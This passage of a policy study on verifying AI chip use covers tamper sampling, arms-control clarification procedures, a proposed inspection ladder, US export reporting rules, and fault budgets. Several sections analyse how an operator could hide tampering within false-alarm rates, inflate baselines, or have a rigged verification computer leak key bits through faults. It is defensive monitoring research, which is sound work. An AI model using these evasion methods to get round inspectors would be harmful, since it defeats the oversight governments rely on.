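The formula for missing chips also gives the size of this sample. If the site removed 365 boards in a year and 36 of them had been altered, a random 30 would include at least one altered board about 95% of the time. If only ten had been altered, the sample would have to be about 95 for the same chance. Examining 24 boards a quarter, or 96 a year, would take 192 person-days at two per board. Opening five would take another 100, bringing the total to about 1.4 full-time posts.

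Manufacturers use much smaller samples. The standard that Lilani and colleagues teach calls for 2% of a batch or five units, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of 30. They report that engineers most commonly examine between one and five, depending on the cost of the part. Five units are enough to find a defect that affects the whole batch, but they are a poor sample for detecting tampering, which may affect only a few units. If one board in ten had been altered, a sample of five would miss every altered board 59% of the time.

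## Asking for an explanation: clarification in stages

An operator often knows why an accelerator raised an alarm long before a laboratory could find out, so asking is usually the easiest way to investigate. But a question from an inspectorate can sound like an accusation, and it warns an operator that has tampered to prepare an answer. Arms-control treaties therefore set out in advance the steps between a first doubt and a formal charge, often with a time limit for each.

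### Time limits in two treaties

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, a state that doubts another's compliance should, whenever possible, ask it directly first. The other state has 10 days to send enough information to settle the doubt, along with an explanation of how the information settles it. Without that explanation, a state could send a pile of documents and leave the reader to work out the answer.

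The doubting state can also go through the Executive Council, a group of 41 member states that oversees the convention. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the other state has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes on the reply within another 24 hours, so a first round takes up to 12 days. If the doubting state finds the reply inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council can have experts examine the available data. A state that is still unsatisfied can call for a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request, the state can take the matter to a conference of all member states.

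A state may skip these steps and request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any place in another member state. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It may shield sensitive equipment unrelated to the doubt. It may also turn away an observer from the requesting state, though the final report must record the refusal. Afterwards, the Council considers whether the request was abusive and, if so, whether the requesting state should pay some of the cost.

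Article IV of the test-ban treaty allows much less time. A state has 48 hours to answer another state's question. If the question goes through the treaty's own Executive Council, the whole exchange can take up to 96 hours. Any request for an on-site inspection must include the result of this clarification or explain why the requesting state skipped it, as Chalmers and Wingo (2024) point out in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for VERTIC, a verification research centre in London. The Council then has 96 hours to decide on the request.

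The two treaties differ most in what happens if the Council can't agree. A challenge inspection for chemical weapons goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it within 12 hours, so it can proceed if only 11 members don't vote against it. A test-ban inspection needs 30 votes out of 51, so 22 members can block it by not voting for it. Chalmers and Wingo cite the US National Academy of Sciences' warning that the Council might demand so much evidence that no inspection ever takes place.

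Nobody can test that warning until the treaty is in force. The chemical weapons procedure has been available for decades, but as far as is publicly known, no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2024. Britain told other members in 2003 that it would request one without prior consultation if a concern was serious and urgent enough. In 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in England, it asked Russia for an explanation through diplomatic channels instead. States are probably cautious partly because an inspection that found nothing would help the accused state. A right to inspect may still deter violations, but an inspectorate for chips shouldn't rely on a measure so drastic that states are afraid to use it.

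### Special inspections and North Korea

The IAEA has a step between asking a question and confronting a state, called complementary access. Under Article 4 of the Additional Protocol, which most states have accepted, inspectors can visit more places than in routine inspections, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. If the agency wants access because of an inconsistency, it must first give the state a chance to explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In every case, it must give the state that chance before drawing a conclusion.

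Special inspections, set out in paragraphs 73 and 77 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, are a stronger measure. The agency can request one if the information it has, including the state's explanations, isn't enough for it to do its job. The state must discuss the request at once, but inspectors need the state's agreement to visit additional places. If the matter is urgent, the agency's Board of Governors can call on the state to act without delay. Romania invited a special inspection in 1992, after a change of government, and it went smoothly.

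North Korea refused a special inspection. In May 1992, it had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but samples that inspectors took at its Yongbyon nuclear site didn't match this account. Plutonium slowly produces americium, which chemical separation removes, so the americium in a sample indicates when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several operations over about three years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that should have come from the same operation.

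For months, the agency asked for explanations, but North Korea's answers didn't fit the measurements. On 9 February 1993, the agency's director general, Hans Blix, requested a special inspection of two places that appeared to hold undeclared waste. North Korea replied that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear work. On 25 February, the Board called on North Korea to accept the inspection. On 12 March, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement that required it to accept safeguards. On 1 April, the Board found it in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council.

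North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June 1993, but the special inspection never took place. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor before inspectors could set aside the rods they needed to work out how much plutonium it had made.

The Board referred North Korea because the state had refused the access it owed and the agency could no longer verify that nothing was missing, although there was no need to prove that the state had hidden plutonium. An inspectorate for chips would need the same power, because otherwise an operator that had tampered could avoid a finding by keeping inspectors out.

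### Closed-door commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, discussed their doubts about each other in private commissions, starting with the Standing Consultative Commission of 1972. In 1973, American officials saw the Soviets building silos of an unfamiliar design, which would have been a violation if they were for additional missiles. The Soviets explained that they were launch-control centres, and according to a 1978 State Department report, further intelligence supported that explanation. Neither side had made a public accusation that it would have had to withdraw.

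The New START treaty of 2010 set up a similar body in Article XII, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was to meet at least twice a year. It worked only while both governments were willing to use it. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. That November it postponed a meeting of the commission. In January 2023 the State Department reported that Russia had breached the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet within the required time. Russia suspended its participation the next month, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

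| Regime | Time to answer a question | How a visit starts | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | 10 days | One state requests it, unless three-quarters of the Council object | Many quiet questions, a few formal ones, no known challenge inspection |
| Test-ban treaty, Article IV | 48 hours, or 96 for the whole exchange through the Council | 30 of 51 Council members vote for it | None, as the treaty is not in force |
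| IAEA safeguards | No general limit | The agency gives notice; a special inspection also needs the state's agreement | Regular questions and complementary access; North Korea refused a special inspection |
| New START, Article XII | Discussion in the commission | Either side picks a declared site, but can't inspect other places on suspicion | Worked until 2020, then broke down |

### The dispute over quiet consultation

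Supporters of quiet consultation argue that it lets a state correct an honest mistake without public embarrassment. The best evidence for this is Britain's 2003 statement that it had written to several states, always informally and in confidence, about omissions and anomalies in their chemical weapons declarations. Some corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit a facility. In other cases, Britain accepted that it could never be completely sure, because accurate information about past activities no longer existed.

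Formal questions have a much worse record. After tests confirmed that a nerve agent had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 states formally asked Russia to describe what it had done about the incident. Russia questioned whether the poisoning had happened, released confidential correspondence and replied with questions of its own. In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked Russia whether it had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia answered no and again asked its own questions. Neither case had concluded when Chalmers and Wingo wrote in 2024.

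Chalmers and Wingo conclude that states can build confidence in private more easily than they can resolve a concern in public. This is plausible, but states tend to go public with the hardest cases, often after private contacts have failed, whereas the Soviet silos and the British letters concerned questions that had an innocent answer. Britain was also judging its own diplomacy, and outsiders cannot count the private consultations that failed.

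The main objection to consultation is that it gives a violator time. During the test-ban negotiations, India, Pakistan and Israel were among the states that wanted clarification to be compulsory before an inspection. Others refused because an inspection depends on evidence that soon disappears, such as radioactive xenon. At Karaj, Iran kept the remains of the destroyed cameras for ten weeks before inspectors saw them. Quiet contacts can also last for years. From 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia exchanged visits to settle doubts about the Soviet biological weapons programme, but by 1995 the arrangement had collapsed with important questions still open.

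Much of this disagreement goes away if inspectors secure evidence that could be lost before the discussion starts. An operator can copy its logs and seal a suspect board on the first day, even if the explanation takes a month. The inspectorate can also publish how many cases are open and how long each has lasted, while keeping their content confidential. Other governments would then notice a case that had been under discussion for six months, without learning anything about the operator's work.

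### A ladder for accelerator anomalies

A chip inspectorate could combine these features in six steps. The time limits in the table are proposals for a site where inspectors work nearby.

| Step | Trigger | Deadline | Evidence the operator owes | If the operator stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator's own report | A tamper alarm, or four missed hourly messages in a row | 24 hours | Serial number, time, suspected cause, any repair ticket | The inspectorate moves to step 2 and records the missing report |
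| 2. Data request | The report is missing, or fits no innocent cause on the agreed list | 48 hours for records, 10 days for an explanation | Original driver logs, door records, camera pictures, nearby temperatures | Inspectors visit the next day |
| 3. Remote check | The records don't settle the matter | 24 hours | A message signed with the original key, and answers to known calculations | Inspectors visit the next day |
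| 4. Visit | The accelerator fails the remote check, or the agreed list calls for a visit | Access within 24 hours | The accelerator, removed parts, and the technician who did the work | The accelerator stops work; a refusal that lasts seven days goes to step 6 |
| 5. Laboratory examination | The visit leaves damage or a change without an explanation | Sealed the same day; 10 days to propose a gentler test; findings within 60 days | Repair history; the maker supplies drawings and reference boards | The laboratory goes ahead without the operator's comments |
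| 6. Political referral | A laboratory finding that no innocent cause explains, a lasting refusal, or a site total above its fault budget | The state replies within 10 days; the governing body meets within 30 | The full file, with the operator's account attached | Governments decide from the file they have |

Step 2 has separate deadlines for records and explanations because explanations take longer. Driver logs already exist, and copying them takes minutes. Finding the cause of a fault can take from several days to more than a month, as in the repair tickets that Kulkarni and colleagues analysed. The Chemical Weapons Convention's 10 days would be enough for many of the simpler faults. For the harder ones, the inspectorate could allow up to 45 days, provided the operator has handed over its records, the accelerator has passed the remote check and nobody has repaired or cleaned the board.

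An operator should never gain more time by staying silent than by answering. If it ignored steps 1 and 2, inspectors would arrive on the fourth day. If it then refused them access, the case would reach the political step on the eleventh day. An operator that answered at the last permitted moment each time could delay a visit until about the thirteenth day. Article IX also sets time limits, but it attaches no automatic consequence to a late or empty reply, so the doubting state has to decide each time whether to press the matter, and it may have diplomatic reasons not to.

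The consequences in the first five steps concern access, and none of them implies guilt. An operator can fail to reply because the network is down or the one engineer who understands the system is ill. The inspectorate would therefore record only that it received no reply, then inspect the accelerator. A government could treat the silence as evidence of tampering at step 6, where it would be accountable for that judgement.

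The agreed list of innocent causes follows the practice of test-ban monitors, who choose discriminants before any dispute. It also limits what the two sides can ask and send. Chalmers and Wingo note that neither the chemical nor the biological weapons treaty restricts the questions or documents in a formal consultation. When Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention in 2022, it submitted 184 pages of scanned documents and 23 working papers, 13 of which repeated versions of its first questions. Parts of its evidence were too blurred to read. An operator could overwhelm an inspectorate in the same way, so the ladder should name the records that count and require them in their original format.

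Requests should also be for particular records. Germany's direct question about riot control agents let Russia reply with a single "no", which nobody could check. Every operator, honest or not, would give the same reply to "Did you tamper with this accelerator?" A request for a hall's door record from midnight to 4 a.m. accuses nobody and gives inspectors something to compare with the camera footage.

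An inspectorate should be able to skip steps, as states can under both treaties, but it should have to give its reasons in writing. If someone may be copying model weights, for example, inspectors would carry out the first three steps at the same time, within hours. A rival government with suspicions could ask the inspectorate to start at step 2. To discourage harassment, the governing body could charge that government for abusive requests, as the chemical weapons Council can consider doing.

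At the example site, all 365 false alarms a year would go through the first step, and the records and remote check would clear all but three or four of them. This assumes that the records exist and that the operator hands them over. A site with poor records would get many more visits, which gives operators a good reason to keep their tickets in order.

### One alarm from start to finish

At 2:10 a.m. on a Tuesday, one accelerator at the example site sends an alarm that its enclosure has been opened, and its hourly messages stop. At 9 a.m. the operator reports that a technician replaced a broken fan. A repair is on the list of innocent causes, but only if the ticket was written before the alarm. The technician wrote this one at 8:30 a.m., more than six hours after it.

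The inspectorate requests the records, which arrive on Wednesday evening. Three neighbouring accelerators had been warming up since 1:05 a.m., as they would if a shared fan had failed. The door record shows that one technician entered the hall at 1:40 and left at 2:35. The camera shows the technician at the right rack, though the open rack door hides their hands for 11 minutes. On Thursday morning the operator restarts the accelerator, which signs a test message with its original key and passes its known-answer tests.

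These results make tampering unlikely, but they don't show what happened inside the enclosure. A late ticket also looks the same whether a technician forgot to file it on time or somebody invented it afterwards. The list therefore calls for a visit whenever somebody has opened an enclosure without an earlier ticket. On Friday, two inspectors find a broken lid seal, a new fan and no marks on the inner wall. The workshop still has the old fan, which no longer turns, and its serial number matches earlier records for that position.

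The remaining concern is the 11 minutes when the technician's hands were hidden. That is far too short to alter an accelerator if the work takes about four person-hours, as the camera example assumed. The inspectors fit a new seal and close the case. They record that a fan failure explains the alarm, that the operator broke the rule on tickets, and that nobody saw the technician's hands for 11 minutes. The case has lasted four days and required half a day of remote work and four person-days for the visit.

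Small differences could have changed the result. If the camera had been broken and the technician had spent six hours in the hall, the inspectors couldn't have cited lack of time as evidence against tampering, and the accelerator would have gone to the laboratory. If the workshop had thrown away the old fan on Tuesday morning, the operator would have lost its best evidence. The rule for preserving failed boards should therefore also cover fans and other removed parts.

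The same late ticket would mean more if it were the tenth that month, so the inspectorate should keep closed cases searchable by technician, rack and cause.

### The duty to report tampering

The Chip Security Act would put something like the first step into American law, though for exporters instead of operators. The version the U.S. House of Representatives received in May 2025 would have required licence holders to report promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. The clause did not define "credible".

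A later version, which the bill's sponsor offered in June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill, drops the word. Under *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the Commerce Department's final rule "may include" a reporting duty. If it did, companies would have to report whenever a chip's security mechanism failed to confirm that the chip had not gone to a forbidden destination. The rule would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. It could also cover cases in which there is "evidence" of tampering, again without a definition.

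The Senate's defence bill also contained the Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in early December that negotiators had made minimal changes to the three chip bills in the package. The final text is unpublished, so its reporting clause could still differ from the June version. The duties may also reach beyond licence holders, since the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) noted that the bill would impose a mandate on some companies that produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips without needing a licence.

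Under the 2025 text, a company would not have to report anything until it learned something suspicious. Under the 2026 text, a lack of information could itself trigger a report, as a missed "all OK" message does. If the example site were abroad and each accelerator had to confirm its location every hour, 200 to 700 accelerators would be out of service at any moment at Delta's rates of availability. A rule without a repair period would therefore produce hundreds of reports a day about ordinary breakdowns. A two-week repair period would prevent most of these reports, because Delta's servers recovered in about two hours on average. One or two boards a day would still be sent away for replacement and be out of contact for longer, but the rule could let a company record those as repairs, with the maker's receipt as evidence.

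Commerce would still have to decide what counts as evidence of tampering, and both obvious definitions fail at a site with many faults. If every tamper alarm counts, the example site would generate 365 reports a year from innocent causes, and officials would soon ignore them. If evidence has to make tampering more likely than not, a company could lawfully report almost nothing, because even after a remote check only about one remaining alarm in ten is real. A company that judged each alarm separately would report none of the 43 such alarms that a cheating site would produce in a year.

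A better definition of "credible" would depend on checks instead of on how strongly a company believes someone tampered. An anomaly would become credible if no cause on a published list of innocent causes could be confirmed within a fixed time, using records that the customer could not have written alone. At the example site, that would mean three or four reports a year from innocent causes, few enough for officials to read. Some signs should count at once, such as a cut through an enclosure wall or a serial number that appears in a country where the chip is not allowed. A company should also report when a site has far more cleared anomalies than similar sites, even if each has an explanation.

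This definition would also make the duty fairer to enforce. A company may hesitate to report a good customer, but the June text would make a violation a breach of export control law, which could push a nervous company to report everything. If the rule names the checks, an official can establish whether the company did them and reported the result on time. A company that did the listed checks, including asking for the logs, would have done its duty even if it missed a clever alteration.

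Neither version requires anyone to ask the data centre's operator for an explanation before a report goes to the Commerce Department. Under the June text, a company could use the repair period to collect the operator's records and attach them to its report. Commerce would have to propose regulations within 270 days of enactment and invite public comments on how companies should submit reports. The proposal could include the list of innocent causes and the operator's right to reply.

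## Judging the explanation: real malfunctions and cover stories

A dead fan and a short visit were enough to settle the case of the late repair ticket. An inspectorate will also hear false explanations that fit every record it can obtain, and true ones that sound like excuses. It has to decide how far to believe each explanation and how many believable ones to accept from the same operator.

### A mismatch without a label

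Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. In the system he proposes, devices on a data centre's network cables take a cryptographic fingerprint of all the traffic. The inspectorate later picks some fingerprints at random, and the operator must produce the matching data. Computers in a sealed-off room then repeat the work to check whether the result matches. Each side brings its own computers, and no verdict leaves the room unless both sets agree.

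An operator that can't produce data matching a fingerprint has failed the check outright. A dead disk could also cause this, but an operator that knows the rule can keep several copies, so it seems fair to hold the operator responsible. The cause is uncertain if repeating the work gives a different result or if the computers in the room disagree with one another.

Cankaya's design relies on a model by the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, in which a cheat wants to stay hidden and gives up if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the gain. Suppose that loss is ten times the gain and the checks find cheating 95% of the time. The expected loss is then 9.5 times the gain, so cheating isn't worthwhile. If governments accept "it was a malfunction" nine times out of ten, the expected loss falls to 0.95 times the gain, and cheating becomes worthwhile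 again. But a government that punished every mismatch would accuse the example site's operator once a day, even if the operator were honest.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before they use it, to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. He also wants them to agree on escalating steps of disclosure and investigation that reliably end in a finding of either technical error or malice. He leaves out what an investigation should involve because that is partly a political question, and asks readers which lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control would carry over. The six-step ladder of clarification is one possible procedure, but it can't guarantee a finding of error or malice, and the historical cases suggest that an inspectorate needs a third finding, "unresolved".

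### Hiding within the fault rate

Readers commenting on the online version of Cankaya's draft thought the attribution problem was more serious. One doubted his claim that random checks need to catch a cheat only once. "Inspector agents", AI programs that read records of an operator's work and judge whether it broke the rules, would do some of the checks. The reader expected these programs to raise so many false alarms that a cheating operator could persuade the inspectorate to disregard them.

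Another commenter argued that a cheat could avoid detection without evading the checks, by keeping its violations within the normal number of false alarms, and that the innocent alarms would teach the inspectorate to dismiss anomalies. The same commenter rejected the idea that the problem is a matter for politicians, because the false-alarm rate comes from the detector and limits what any investigation can conclude. A further comment suggested that operators could exploit their influence over the sampling method and the agreed number of faults.

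Unlike alarm fatigue, this effect would work even on rested, careful inspectors. Someone who has investigated 365 alarms and found an innocent cause each time has good reason to expect another innocent cause next time.

Cankaya's answers cover part of the objection. When someone complained that computers can't repeat AI work exactly, he replied that identical results are normal under fixed conditions, at least for inference (running a finished model). Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that software can reproduce an accelerator's rounding errors exactly, even without the same model of chip. The checker needs to know the type of chip, the exact model weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. The main exception is work in which the order of additions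 depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

If this holds at scale, rounding would no longer be an innocent explanation for a mismatch in inference, and the main ones left would be hardware faults and wrongly logged settings. The commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before, so spot checks take a lot of compute. For inspector agents, Cankaya sets the goal of sufficient detection with a low false-alarm rate, but the commenters were asking how to reach it, and Cankaya lists the agents' robustness as an open research question.

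Suppose an inspector agent examines 10,000 requests a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, which makes ten false alarms a day. If one request in 10,000 broke the rules and the agent caught every violation in its sample, there would be about 11 alarms a day, a difference too small to notice. Over a year, however, the total would rise from 3,650 to 4,015. That increase is six times the standard deviation of a random yearly count, so anyone who knew the false-alarm rate accurately would see it. If the inspectorate knew the rate only to within 10%, the whole increase could be an error in its estimate. The commenters are right that a cheat can hide behind single alarms, but it can hide in the yearly total only if the inspectorate has not measured the false-alarm rate accurately enough.

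### What became of four official explanations

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, which would have pointed to a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. This was a reasonable explanation, since livestock do catch anthrax, and people kept falling ill for about six weeks, which seemed too long for a single leak. When Soviet doctors presented the account in the United States in 1988, some American scientists found it plausible.

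Tainted meat would have sickened people wherever it was sold, and would mostly have damaged the gut. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from the autopsies even though the KGB had taken the hospital's records. In 1993 they and two colleagues reported on 42 victims, whose chests had the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. A year later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in Science showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory. Animals had died farther along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak. Inhaled spores can lie dormant in the lungs, which explains why the outbreak lasted six weeks. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

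The second case did not end that way. On 8 August 2019, an explosion during a Russian missile engine test at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, released radioactive material. Two days later, the two nearest Russian stations in the test-ban monitoring network, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data just before particles from the blast were likely to arrive, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). The Independent reported that Russia told the CTBTO the stations had "communication and network issues". More stations had stopped sending data by 13 August.

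The case for a cover-up is fairly strong. The ministry that ran the missile test also runs the stations, and two stations that were away from the radioactive cloud kept working, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). Michael Schöppner, a scientist who works closely with the CTBTO, told DW that four or five of the seven stations could have gone silent because they were deliberately switched off, since those were the ones in the path of the air. A Russian deputy foreign minister later said that sharing the data was "purely voluntary", according to IFLScience's *Russia's Radiation Sensors Mysteriously Went Offline After Superweapon Explosion Two Weeks Ago* (2019). His statement defends switching the stations off, which fits badly with a network fault.

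*The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a calculation by the scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would independently go quiet within days of each other. For example, if each of seven stations were independently silent 5% of the time (an invented figure), five or more would be silent together only about six times in a million. But Russia claimed a network problem, and one fault in a shared network could silence all five. The calculation makes coincidence very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out either a network fault or a cover-up.

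Other evidence points away from a cover-up, or at least complicates that explanation. The Independent noted that one silent station, Bilibino in the far east, lay outside the mapped path of the cloud. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, said that Bilibino and another Siberian station, Peleduy, had resumed and were sending the missing data, and he praised the Russian operators' "excellent cooperation", as RFE/RL reported. A station that has lost only its connection should be able to send its missing data later. But he didn't mention Dubna and Kirov, whose data mattered most, in that message.

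Even if the switch-off was deliberate, it wouldn't have been hiding a nuclear test, since the accident probably involved a small reactor in a missile engine. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarming people at home or to protect the engine's design. Operators of accelerators may likewise lie about an alarm to hide a safety accident, an embarrassing mistake or a commercial secret. An inspectorate should therefore record a false explanation as an offence in itself, but not treat it as proof of tampering.

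The remaining two cases both concern uranium particles in Iran. In 2003, IAEA inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites, although Iran said it had never enriched uranium. Iran replied that the traces had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts it had bought abroad. This explanation was convenient, and it contradicted Iran's earlier claim to have developed the machines itself. But the agency could check it, because the parts came from Pakistan, which gave the agency similar components to sample in 2005. That September, the agency reported that the results, on balance, supported a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles.

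Iran was also hiding enrichment work at the time. It had renovated a workshop before letting inspectors take samples there, and in October 2003 it admitted that it had enriched small amounts of uranium in that workshop. A true explanation for one anomaly therefore didn't rule out other violations at the site.

The agency has been much less satisfied with Iran's explanations for uranium at other places. Since 2019 it has investigated four sites that Iran had never declared, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025). In 2023 the agency accepted that Iran's explanation for the particles at one of them, Marivan, was possible. For the other three, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) found that Iran had given no technically credible explanation, and assessed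 that the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog* quotes the agency as writing that Iran had "sanitised locations". In June 2025 the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, in a resolution that described the cleaning and the inaccurate explanations as apparently consistent with concealment, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*.

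Iran has suggested that saboteurs contaminated the sites. The Permanent Mission of Iran's *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, Iran's reply to the report, argues that the absence of any evidence of diversion to military use confirms that its programme is peaceful. But in January 2026 the IAEA told Iran that without declarations, reports and access it "would not be able to conclude" that nobody had diverted nuclear material (IAEA, 2026). An inspectorate for chips can likewise refuse to vouch for an operator without proving that its explanation is a lie.

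### Three tests for an explanation

Inspectors can best test an explanation by checking something else it implies, preferably in records that the operator doesn't hold. The tainted-meat explanation implied a certain pattern of illness, and the imported-parts explanation implied that similar parts in Pakistan would carry the same particles. Sabotage by an unknown outsider implies almost nothing, so no finding could count against it. It could still be true, since saboteurs exist, but inspectors can't give much credit to an explanation that would fit any evidence.

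For accelerators, the inspectorate could prepare a list like this one.

| Explanation | What else should be true | A pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A fan failed | Neighbouring chips warmed up before the alarm | Fans fail mostly where no camera can see the rack |
| A battery went flat | Batteries of the same age are also low | Only new batteries fail |
| A firmware update upset the sensors | Other sites with the same update have the same alarms | The alarms began before the update |
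| The network was down | Missing messages arrive later, complete and in order | Ordinary traffic from the same rack never stopped |
| A technician forgot the ticket | Door records and parts orders match the repair | The same few racks lack tickets every month |

The right-hand column suggests a second test, whether faults recur where cheating would be useful. At the example site, a hall with a tenth of the accelerators should have about 37 false alarms a year, and chance alone would produce 47 or more in about 5% of years. If tampering added nine alarms, all in that hall, the hall's count would reach 47 in about 40% of years.

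This works only if the inspectorate names the hall beforehand, for example because it runs the most sensitive work. If it tests all ten halls and looks for the worst, it has ten chances of a false result. To keep the overall chance of one at 5%, it would have to raise the limit for each hall to 54 alarms, and the nine extra alarms would then bring a hall up to that limit only about once in eight years. A cluster noticed afterwards is a reason to watch the hall next year.

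The third test is whether the operator preserved the evidence. Tampering causes about one in ten of the alarms that remain after a remote check. Suppose honest operators can produce the failed part 90% of the time, and operators that have tampered can do so 30% of the time, perhaps because they found or broke a suitable part. If the operator produces the part, the chance of tampering falls from 10% to about 4%. If it can't, the chance rises to about 44%. These rates are invented, but failing to produce the part would usually shift the odds more than producing it, because most honest operators that know the rule will have kept the part.

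Missing evidence is not enough on its own to show a cover-up, because honest people lose evidence too. At Karaj, concealment, carelessness or an explosion could each have explained the missing camera memory equally well. At the Iranian workshop, Iran altered the site before inspectors took samples, yet its explanation for most of the highly enriched particles held up. Missing evidence is a much better test when the parties have agreed on a rule for preserving failed parts, because losing a part then breaks the rule whatever the reason.

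### A fault budget

Some cover stories will pass all three tests. An operator that prepares each one well could have every alarm cleared, but the alarms would still add up. A fault budget is a number of faults, agreed in advance, above which the inspectorate investigates the total as well as each individual fault.

The example site expects 365 false alarms a year. If they occur independently, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 19 (the square root of 365). A budget that triggers a review at 397 alarms would therefore lead to a review of an honest operator about once in 20 years. Tampering with 50 chips would add about 45 real alarms, and the count would then reach 397 in about three years out of four. Tampering with ten chips would add nine, and the count would reach 397 in only about one year in eight.

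These results assume that the inspectorate knows the innocent rate exactly. It will have only an estimate, and the budget has to allow for the error in that estimate.

| How the inspectorate learned the innocent rate | Alarms that trigger a review | Chance of a review if tampering adds 45 alarms | If it adds 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the rate exactly | 397 | 3 in 4 | 1 in 8 |
| It counted for a year (error about 5%) | 410 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 |
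| It counted for 100 days (error about 10%) | 433 | 3 in 10 | 1 in 13 |

If the baseline alarm rate is uncertain by 10%, tampering would have to add nearly 140 alarms a year to be detected 95% of the time using the budget, compared with about 66 if the rate were known exactly. More accurate baselines would therefore help a lot, and they cost much less than better sensors.

Counting alarms over several years helps detect steady, large-scale cheating. If the rate of innocent alarms is known, 45 extra alarms a year would exceed a two-year budget about 94% of the time. Nine extra alarms a year would still fall within a ten-year budget more often than not, and no generation of accelerators is likely to stay in service that long. The budget does not protect against a thief who tampers with one chip.

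The other weak assumption is that alarms are independent. A single pump failure can trip alarms on 1,000 accelerators and use up more than two years' budget. The budget should therefore count causes rather than alarms, and it needs a rule on who decides which alarms share a cause. Otherwise an operator could avoid a review by blaming inconvenient alarms on whichever breakdown happened that day.

Going over the budget is only weak evidence of cheating. Suppose one site in 100 tampers with 50 chips. In a year, about five honest sites would exceed the budget of 397, and the cheating site would have a three-in-four chance of doing so, so roughly one flagged site in eight would be guilty. That is too low to justify an accusation, but it is far higher than the one in 800 for a single alarm, and it justifies rechecking the alarms the inspectorate has already cleared, starting with those it cleared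 on the operator's word.

The inspectorate can set a second, much smaller budget for alarms that stay unexplained after the remote check. At the example site, innocent causes would produce three or four of these a year on average, and eight or more in about 3% of years. If the remote check confirms 95% of tampered chips, as the earlier example assumed, nine alarms from tampered chips would push the count to eight or more about 92% of the time. This budget is far more sensitive than the one for the total, but it depends on the remote check. If an operator's records were good enough to get tampered chips cleared, those chips' alarms would appear only in the total of 365, so the inspectorate needs both budgets.

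Cankaya's draft also contains a fault budget, mainly to protect the operator. If the computers in the sealed room disagree, the inspectorate can see that no verdict came out. A malicious computer could deliberately fail or not depending on something secret in the operator's data, and so pass the inspectorate one bit (a yes or a no) each time. Over 365 such faults, it could leak more than the 256 bits of a typical encryption key. The operator therefore has its own reason to ask whether a fault was an accident, and the parties should agree on separate limits for the operator's equipment and the inspectorate's.

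### Why operators may inflate the baseline

The budget is based on the innocent rate, so an operator gains if the inspectorate overestimates that rate. Suppose the inspectorate believes the example site has about 402 false alarms a year, 10% more than it really has. The review would then start at about 435 alarms, and the chance of catching a cheat who adds 45 alarms would drop from three in four to about one in nine.

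An operator with no plans to cheat has a similar motive, because a generous budget spares it reviews in a year of bad luck. Its engineers may also sincerely prefer to quote a cautious figure. An inflated estimate is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and the inspectorate should expect one from almost every operator. Operators also have a reason to quote a lower figure, since they want to look dependable, but this reason is weaker if the alarm figures stay confidential.

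The inspectorate can check the baseline like any other declaration. If an operator had a true total of 365 alarms in a year and invented 10% more, a random sample of 30 would include at least one invented alarm about 94% of the time. Examiners would then have to recognise it, perhaps because there was no failed part or the neighbouring temperatures hadn't changed. The maker's warranty returns and the parts orders can help, since an operator that claims many broken fans should also have bought many fans.

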